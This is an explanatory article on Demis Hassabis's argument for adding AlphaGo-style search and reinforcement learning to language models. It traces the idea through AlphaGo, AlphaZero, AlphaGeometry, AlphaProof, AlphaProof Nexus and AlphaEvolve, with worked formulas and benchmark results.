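# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on combining search and reinforcement learning with language models

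## AlphaGo's method and Hassabis's case for adding it to language models

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and ran it, and then the merged Google DeepMind, until 5 August 2026. That day, he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

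Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Hassabis has argued since 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need LLMs and probably also a way to plan by trying out possible steps and following the promising ones further. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. His template for adding planning is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He made much of this case in 2023 and 2024, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind.

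### What a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It is first trained on a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After the initial training, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. People rate the model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

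A typical chatbot of early 2023 produced its answer in one pass, token by token. Its procedure did not include drafting several continuations, checking where each one led and keeping the best, which is most of what a Go program does.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program cannot search every possible sequence. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described two networks that AlphaGo uses to reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so that AlphaGo can concentrate on a few. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so AlphaGo does not have to follow every line to the end of the game.

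The team first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games people had played online on the KGS Go Server. They adjusted the network to raise the probability of the move the human player had made, just as LLMs are trained to predict the next word. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

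The team then trained the policy network to win games rather than imitate moves. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no reward before the game ended. Training raised the probability of moves from the games it won. The new policy beat the old one in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

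The value network needed self-play for a different reason. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a single result, so a network trained on the KGS games memorised who had won. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the stronger policy play against itself and collected another 30 million positions, each from a separate game. Trained on these, the network had nearly the same error on training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

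In a match, AlphaGo combines the networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the current board position. Each simulation moves down the tree, choosing a move at every position, until it reaches a position at the edge. There the policy network supplies probabilities for the next moves. The program evaluates the position with the value network and with a quick play-out to the end of the game. The play-out uses a crude policy that picks a move in two microseconds, while the main policy network takes three milliseconds. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update its record of every move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

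Everything depends on how a simulation chooses its way down. At each position it takes the move with the highest score on this rule:

Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N(parent) is the total number of visits to all the moves from this position, N(move) is the number of visits to this one, and the constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term starts high for moves with a high P and shrinks as they are visited more, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

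Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 35 visits from some position. Move A has a P of 0.6, a Q of 0.50 and 30 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × √35 / 31, or about 0.61. Move B has a P of 0.1, a Q of 0.55 and 5 visits, so its score is 0.55 + 0.1 × √35 / 6, or about 0.65. The next simulation goes to B, although the policy learned from human games gives A six times the probability. If neither average changed, B would also get the two visits after that, and then A would get one. If B's average had been 0.50, like A's, the search would have stayed with A. The policy therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but the results can outweigh it. However, a good move with a P near zero may go unvisited for a very long time.

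AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first win by a program over a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cited move 37 of the second game as an example of a new and creative strategy. Although AlphaGo was first trained on human games, its selection rule can produce such a move, because the policy only has to give the move some probability for the search to be able to explore and choose it.

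### Taking the human games away

In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a new program, AlphaGo Zero, from random play. It had one network with two outputs, policy and value, and no quick play-outs. The larger change was to put the search inside the training. At every move of a self-play game, the search spreads its visits over the possible moves, and that spread is usually a better guide to play than the network's own probabilities. Training then pulls the network towards it by reducing

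(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and v the result that the network predicted, while π is the share of visits the search gave each move and p the network's probability for it. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn gives the network something better to imitate.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network of the same design on expert human moves. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues had warned that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns from it, and in Go they seem to have been right. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences for itself, then came to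 play previously unknown variations more often.

The same work includes a direct measurement of how much search adds. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185. Without search, playing only the move its network gave the highest probability, it had a rating of 3,055, a little below the program that had beaten Fan Hui. The gap understates the contribution of search, because the network had learned its moves by imitating the search.

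In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method beyond Go with AlphaZero, a single algorithm that they applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. In chess, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong.

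The generality of these programs was limited, though, because each had the rules of its game. The search used the rules to determine exactly which position would follow from any move, and training used them to determine who had won. For most of what people ask of it, a language model has no equivalent way to do either.

### The case for planning on top of language models

By the spring of 2023, Hassabis was treating AlphaGo's approach as a general method. In *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, his slides of 19 May for the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Hassabis (2023) described AlphaGo as using a model to guide a search. Two months later, he applied the idea to chatbots in an interview with Nilay Patel (2023), *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*. He predicted that planning and deep RL would return in "the next wave", alongside what generative models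 could already do, and said that chatbots lacked planning, reasoning and memory.

At that point he had more than one design in mind. He told Patel that an LLM might pass a chess position or a protein to a specialised system and report the answer in ordinary language. He was also openly undecided about whether AGI needed new breakthroughs. He thought larger models might reach it or might stop improving first, and that a laboratory with Google's resources could pursue both scaling and new methods until the results came in.

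Hassabis gave his fullest statement in February 2024 in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he linked language models and planning much more closely. He said that better and better LLMs, as reliable models of the world, are "necessary, but probably insufficient" for AGI. On top of them, Google DeepMind was working on planning mechanisms like AlphaZero's, which would use the model to work out concrete plans. He suggested that such a system might chain lines of reasoning together and search very large spaces of possibilities.

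The "probably" is important because Hassabis had underestimated scaling before and had reason to be cautious about its limits. In the same interview, he said that five years earlier he would have expected abstract concepts to require another algorithmic breakthrough, but that LLMs seemed to have learned them implicitly from data. He called his view that both scaling and invention were needed a loose bet.

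In AlphaGo, the human-trained policy supplied P, the first guess about which moves deserved attention. Hassabis wanted an LLM to do the same for problems in general, as a "prior" that narrows the search before it begins. An odd result from the original AlphaGo supports this idea. Although the RL policy was a much stronger player, Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the policy trained to imitate people. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL had concentrated on the single best one. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might well offer similar variety.

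But Hassabis wanted the LLM to do more than AlphaGo's networks did. The rules of Go determine the result of each move, but a model planning a business or an experiment has to predict the result of each step itself, and an early mistake undermines the predictions that follow. This is presumably why he so strongly emphasized making the models more accurate.

**Model quality and search.** Dwarkesh Patel asked how anyone would pay for this, given that AlphaGo had to run a neural network at each node of its tree. Hassabis pointed to cheaper computing and more efficient training, and said that a better model needs less search. He estimated that before a move, traditional chess programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examine millions of positions, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster a few hundred. He put Einstein at the far end of this scale, saying his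 mental model of physics was so accurate that he needed only a little exploration around the right point.

The figures are imprecise. Silver and colleagues measured 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero in chess and 70 million for Stockfish. At the one minute per move of their matches, AlphaZero would have examined nearly five million positions, so "tens of thousands" is right for a second of search but not for a whole move. Stockfish, which did not win a game, examined almost 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero, so the ratio is still sound.

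Searching fewer positions does not reduce computing proportionally. Silver and colleagues noted in 2016 that their networks took several orders of magnitude more computation to evaluate than the usual hand-made rules. A comparison of two AlphaGo versions gives better evidence for the trade-off. The version that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, spread over many machines, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0 on a single machine with four. The improvement was in the network, and it reduced the hardware needed. In early 2024 it was still unclear whether an LLM, which is far larger than any Go network, would allow the same reduction.

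Dwarkesh Patel also asked whether models could get past the limited supply of human text by learning from their own output. Hassabis said he was very optimistic. He thought plenty of human data remained unused, especially video, and expected more data to come from realistic simulations and self-play, in which systems talk to each other or compete as copies of AlphaGo did.

Patel pressed him on how such data would add anything the model didn't already contain. Hassabis talked about studying a data set for gaps and generating material to fill them, and said that a whole science was still needed. That addresses coverage but doesn't explain what would make the new material correct. AlphaGo Zero had solved that problem because its search produced better moves than its network, and the final score exposed any that only looked better. Self-play between two chatbots has no final score to provide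 that check.

Although AlphaGo Zero did better without learning from people, Hassabis thought the quickest and most plausible route to AGI was to start from what people have already put on the web. He expected the final system to contain a large multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text) with planning and search on top. He accepted that an AGI could in theory learn from scratch, and said that some of his colleagues were pursuing this.

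The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A Go game between two players making random moves still ends with a winner, so even an untrained network gets a useful signal from every game. Random text, however, almost never forms a working program or a valid proof. A learner starting from nothing at either task could take an extremely long time to succeed even once, and an LLM's knowledge makes that first success achievable.

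Moving away from human data may also leave people unable to follow how a system reached its answer, a concern Dwarkesh Patel raised. A model that predicts the next token has to stay close to how people write and, perhaps, think, but a model rewarded only for results does not. Hassabis replied at first that a system needs some grounding in reality to achieve anything there, which addresses competence more than whether people can follow the system. AlphaGo Zero is a small example of this concern, since it played better than the network trained on expert games but was worse at predicting experts' moves.

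### Who decides what counts as winning

The most serious difficulty raised in the interview was how to specify the reward. Go has a winner, and Dwarkesh Patel asked whether anything comparable could indicate to an LLM that a line of thought was good. Hassabis acknowledged that DeepMind had chosen games partly because the reward is so easy to specify, and that for real-world problems it can be a lot harder to find a goal general enough to be useful and specific enough to point the system the right way. But he said that in science there are usually ways to specify the goal.

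That is a fair answer for science, up to a point. A chemist can say exactly what a drug should do, but finding out whether a given molecule does it may take years. AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million games in three days. This kind of training needs a goal that a machine can check quickly and easily, over and over, and many scientific goals are clear but slow or difficult to check. The answer is less useful outside science, because it doesn't provide a way to score how good an essay is or how wise a piece of advice is.

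In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Hassabis gave narrower criteria for problems suited to this kind of AI: an enormous space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He still called the approach very general and said that many problems fit it. But the criteria made a requirement of what had been a difficulty in February, and most chatbot uses do not meet it. Formal mathematics meets it almost as neatly as Go does, because a program can check a finished proof line by line. Google DeepMind had already built AlphaProof to search for such proofs.

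## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: searching for proofs that a program can check

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Full marks require a proof. Google DeepMind built two systems that write proofs that a program can check. AlphaGeometry, published in *Nature* in January 2024, handles plane geometry. AlphaProof, announced that July, handles algebra, number theory and combinatorics.

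### AlphaGeometry

Many olympiad geometry problems are hard because the proof needs a point, line or circle that the question doesn't mention. Once someone adds it, the rest is often routine deduction. AlphaGeometry divides this work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the diagram until it has derived every fact it can. If the goal is not among them, the language model proposes an extra point and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. The program searches by following many proposals at once and dropping the less promising ones.

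AlphaGeometry's language model learned from about 100 million synthetic examples, which a program generated from random diagrams, so it needed no human proofs. It was trained without RL. The model learned to predict the text of the examples, and its own successes and failures never changed its weights. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems, compared with ten for the best earlier baseline. The London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president called the results "stunning and breathtaking", while Mikhail Burtsev, one of the institute's scientists, thought discovering new mathematics would be harder.

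*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) describes a system with a Gemini-based language model, more synthetic data, a much faster engine and a way to share results between separate search trees. Its extended formal language could express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of all the problems from those years, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry.

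A trained model was clearly not essential for solving the original 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 21 of them without a neural network, using a decades-old technique that turns geometry into algebraic equations. Adding that technique to AlphaGeometry raised its score to 27. The solver in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) chose extra points by hand-written rules of thumb and solved 28. When it added points at random, it still solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry. Differences in the engines may account for some of these results.

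Another laboratory later applied RL to geometry. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a general LLM to propose facts and constructions, read the engine's response and try again, up to 200 times. It solved 44 of 50 problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. It was trained on 13,000 specialised examples, while AlphaGeometry 2 used about 300 million, but the 13,000 doesn't include the data the LLM had already been pretrained on.

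### Proof as a one-player game

AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which mathematical statements and proofs are code. A user builds a proof with tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, one tactic could introduce p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. Lean then shows the available facts and the goals still to be proved. When no goals remain, Lean's core program checks the whole proof.

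Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treated proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position is Lean's list of facts and goals, a move is a tactic, and Lean computes the exact position that follows. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof scores higher.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need a proof. The return then depends only on the subgoal with the longest proof. If two subgoals need 3 and 7 tactics, the return is −7, not −10. Two subgoals of 5 tactics each would give −5 for the same total number of tactics, so the rule encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

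A network with 3 billion parameters guides the search. Its value output estimates how many tactics a proof still needs. Its policy output is harder to produce than AlphaGo's, because a Go program can list the legal moves, while a tactic can be almost any line of text. The policy therefore generates six candidate tactics at a time. Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. If the search keeps returning to a state, the policy generates more tactics for it.

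The search chooses its path down the tree with a modified version of AlphaGo's rule. Q is now 0.99^(n−1), where n is the estimated number of tactics left, so a path with ten left scores 0.91 and one with 70 left scores 0.50. The rule also replaces P, the policy's probability, with P^(1/τ). Hubert and colleagues set τ at 200, which makes the weights nearly equal, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.997 and 0.989. Unlike AlphaGo's policy, AlphaProof's therefore matters mainly because it determines which tactics the search can try.

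When a state has several subgoals, AlphaProof's search favours the one that looks hardest, since the proof will need all of them. AlphaProof also keeps a single tree for the whole attempt and can go back to any part of it, whereas AlphaGo had to commit to a move and wait for its opponent.

### Eighty million practice problems

The network first learned from human material, predicting about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text and then imitating about 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, a library written by Lean's users.

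To learn by RL, a prover needs many different statements to practise on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. People had written relatively few statements in Lean, so the team trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. From about 1 million problems written by people, the model produced some 80 million formal statements, including many versions of the same problem.

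On 50 representative IMO problems, the model's first translation was correct only 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still useful for practice, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Producing all these statements took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), compared with about 80,000 for the main RL training.

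During that training, a scheduling program gave AlphaProof statements and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The scheduler favoured statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others, and it allowed more search after each failure. The network then learned to reproduce the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted, along with some steps from Mathlib. AlphaGo Zero's network had instead learned from how often its search visited each move.

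As training went on, AlphaProof needed far less search for the same result. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more. Hassabis had told Dwarkesh Patel that a better model needs less search, and successive versions of AlphaProof show this effect.

### Learning during the test

AlphaProof can apply more computation to a hard problem by searching for longer or by using test-time RL, which trains the network further on that problem.

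For test-time RL, Gemini writes variants of the target problem: special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. It then writes variants of the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof runs its usual RL loop on these and on the target. This makes sense because the network learns only from successful attempts, so a problem it never solves provides no training data. An easier variant may provide some, and the tactics that solve it may also work on the target.

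Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts.

| Average computation per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
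| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

These gains required large increases in computation. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computation by 360 and adds 10.5 percentage points. Going from there to 500 TPU-days multiplies it by another 1,000 and adds 14.6 percentage points. Without a figure for plain search at the larger budgets, it is hard to tell how much of the second gain came from learning rather than extra computation.

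Results in combinatorics hardly improved. This may be because the translation model was weakest there, translating only a third of its test problems correctly, which may have left AlphaProof with poorer training material.

### The 2024 olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The contest judges had agreed to this because they cared more about whether the system could solve the problems than whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the team's translation model succeeded on P1, P2 and P6. AlphaProof solved the same three problems, so human translation was probably not decisive.

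Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the numbers with some property. Lean can check a proposed answer but doesn't supply one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated 500 candidates for each such problem, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for P1 and 98% for P2, but only 7% for P6.

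Finding the answer can be a large part of solving an olympiad problem, but the published proofs leave this out. In the Lean community's thread on the work, Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), one reader noticed that the proof of P2 shows that (1, 1) is the only solution but not how anyone would think of it. An LLM trained on human text had guessed that answer.

AlphaProof proved P1, P2 and P6 after two to three days of test-time RL on each, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. Only five contestants solved P6, the hardest problem of the year. AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4, the geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language, by adding a point that created several pairs of similar triangles. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, P3 and P5.

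The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four proofs full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. Google DeepMind noted in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that the gold-medal threshold was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Gowers called one non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". A year later, Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

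### How much came from experience

Hubert and colleagues present AlphaProof as evidence for learning from "grounded experience", meaning attempts that Lean has checked. The training curve supports their view. At the start of RL, the network could only imitate human proof steps. Its results on problems it had not trained on kept improving as it learned from its own proofs. By then most of its training examples were its own, kept in a store that could hold 60 million steps, 200 times the number taken from Mathlib. The initial training text might have included informal solutions to old IMO problems, but that can't explain the 2024 results.

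AlphaProof had much more human help than AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go. People wrote the million original problems, the text used in pretraining, and the definitions and theorems in Mathlib. The team also added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics to Lean. This reliance on human knowledge makes AlphaProof closer to the original AlphaGo, and to the route Hassabis expected to be quickest for AGI.

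AlphaProof was more than a chatbot with planning added. A small specialised model wrote the proofs, while Gemini translated the training problems, guessed answers and wrote variants. Gemini's guesses were useful even though it makes mistakes, because Lean checked proofs reliably.

The paper acknowledges that few academic groups could afford the training and that days of computation per problem is too long. It also says that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics often involves inventing new ones.

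The specialists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* disagreed about what the result meant. Clara Grima, a mathematician in Seville, thought AlphaProof had shown ingenuity, which people usually consider the most human quality. Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist in Valladolid, thought such systems succeed by making small changes to exercises they have seen, and would probably fail on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Test-time RL does depend on practising with similar problems, but AlphaProof had to find the connecting proof itself. Calonge's account is also hard to reconcile with its success on a problem that nearly every contestant failed to solve. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) makes the narrower criticism that AlphaProof finds new routes through existing ideas but doesn't create new concepts,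 which is consistent with its results so far.

The AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras went further, saying that AlphaProof could not solve entirely new problems and that nothing suggested it would move into advanced research even in the medium term. About six months later, the first of these claims no longer held.

### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, which gives the LLM the leading role. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof with gaps, then revises it using Lean's error messages. It can also call AlphaProof to fill a gap.

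One problem, open since 1996, concerns sums of two whole numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether such sums make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, once N is large enough. Gemini sketched a proof that they don't, with four gaps. AlphaProof filled three but not the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. Gemini then broke the fourth into smaller steps, and after a few more revisions AlphaProof proved the rest.

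The full version of Nexus runs several of these attempts at once and keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper Gemini model ranks the proofs, and new attempts build on the promising ones. Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, or variants of them, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the questions had been open for 56 years. Nexus also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

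Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and some of the statements were wrong. For the base-3 and base-4 problem, Nexus first proved a version that used a different definition of "density" from the one intended. The team corrected the statement and Nexus solved it again. People still had to check that each formal statement matched the problem mathematicians had intended.

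Other groups had also built such systems by then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also removed parts of Nexus and tried the nine Erdős problems again. Surprisingly, a basic version with only Gemini, Lean and repeated attempts solved all nine. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none, and the basic version also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic version on two of the problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

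This weakens the case for adding AlphaZero-style tree search to an LLM, at least for these problems. The test left out the test-time RL behind the 2024 medal, so it did not show AlphaProof at its strongest. But the team had chosen the nine problems because the full system could solve them, which makes the basic version's perfect score more impressive. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit better LLMs and Lean's feedback, and think the full system's remaining advantage may shrink as LLMs improve.

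## AlphaEvolve: searching over programs with a language model

In May 2025, a year before AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs instead of proofs. It uses an evolutionary search that keeps a population of candidate programs, uses Gemini to vary the good ones, and retains the programs that score well.

### One round of the search

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that starts with two things from the user. One is a program that runs, however badly it performs, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The other is an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. If the user wants the largest graph with some property, the function runs the program to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. Each round then has five steps:

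1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as a relevant paper.
3. Gemini replies with edits, each consisting of a passage in the parent program and the code that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluation function runs and scores the new program.
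5. The new program and its scores go into the database, where later rounds can use them.

AlphaEvolve uses two versions of Gemini. Flash, which is smaller and faster, produces most of the ideas, and Pro, which is stronger, contributes occasional better ones. To save computing, AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first and runs harder tests only on those that do well.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, because if it always returned the highest scorer, Gemini would soon be making small changes to a single idea. It borrows from two older methods. One divides the programs into "islands" that develop mostly separately, and the other keeps the best program of each of many different kinds. A mediocre program can therefore survive if it works differently from the rest.

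For most of the mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search program. It receives the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that this helps because a call to an LLM is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that tries millions of candidates at little extra cost.

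AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), also paired an LLM with an evaluation function. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli says this made the model's hallucinations useful, because the evaluator could pick out the few that were real insights. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small LLM. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. It also benefits from larger models, which FunSearch did not.

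### Search without training

AlphaEvolve does not change Gemini's weights during a run. The database improves, so Gemini sees better examples in its prompts, but Gemini learns nothing that would help with the next problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with methods that adapt a model's weights to the problem, as AlphaProof does with test-time RL. AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence about search on top of an LLM, which is one part of Hassabis's proposal, but it provides little evidence about what RL adds.

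Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, discussed AlphaEvolve on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said that LLMs propose possible solutions and that evolutionary computing on top of them finds a new part of the search space. He compared this with AlphaGo, whose tree search found move 37. In his account, the model captures what people already know, and the search goes beyond it as long as there is an objective to guide it. He also said that older evolutionary methods had never managed to produce new properties, and he hoped that LLMs might overcome this.

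This claim was broader than the one he made to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024, when his example was planning like AlphaZero's. He now treated tree search as one option among many and thought that even fairly simple search could help a model find something new. The comparison with AlphaGo is loose, because AlphaGo needed its value network to judge unfinished games, whereas AlphaEvolve's candidates are complete programs that the evaluator can score directly.

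### Results in mathematics and at Google

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched results are probably the best possible.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 unit spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The largest possible number of such spheres is called the kissing number. AlphaEvolve also lowered an upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and reduced the side length of a hexagon holding a set of smaller hexagons from 4.000 to 3.942.

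At Google, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if much of its processor is idle. Suppose a job would take a fraction x of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction y of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

−(x + y + x/y + y/x)

and the scheduler favours machines with higher scores. If the job would take 20% of both, the score is −(0.4 + 2), or −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory, the score is −(0.5 + 4.25), or −4.75. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly and leaves plenty of each.

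The team developed the rule on a simulator, tested it on unseen data, and measured its effect in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that it had been in use for over a year. Google chose the rule, which was found by search with an LLM, over a deep RL system because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

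AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, but Google's other design tools found the same improvement independently.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's new way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) received much of the publicity. The ordinary method for 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He had reportedly been trying to prove that eight were necessary, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

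AlphaEvolve found this method by having Gemini edit a program that searched for it. Each method with r multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of r simpler arrays. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the sum is nearly right. Over several edits, Gemini added random noise, changed how the program made its adjustments and introduced a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator then rounded the numbers, so any successful method was exact.

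The saving in multiplications grows with the size of the matrices because the entries can themselves be blocks. To multiply two n×n matrices, a program divides each into a 4×4 grid of blocks and performs 48 block multiplications, each by the same method. Each time n grows by a factor of 4, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48. The total is therefore n raised to the power log₄48, or about 2.792, compared with log₄49, or about 2.807, for a method that uses 49 block multiplications. Additions don't affect either exponent. Multiplying 4,096×4,096 matrices takes six levels of division, so the total falls from 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) to 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion), a saving of 12%.

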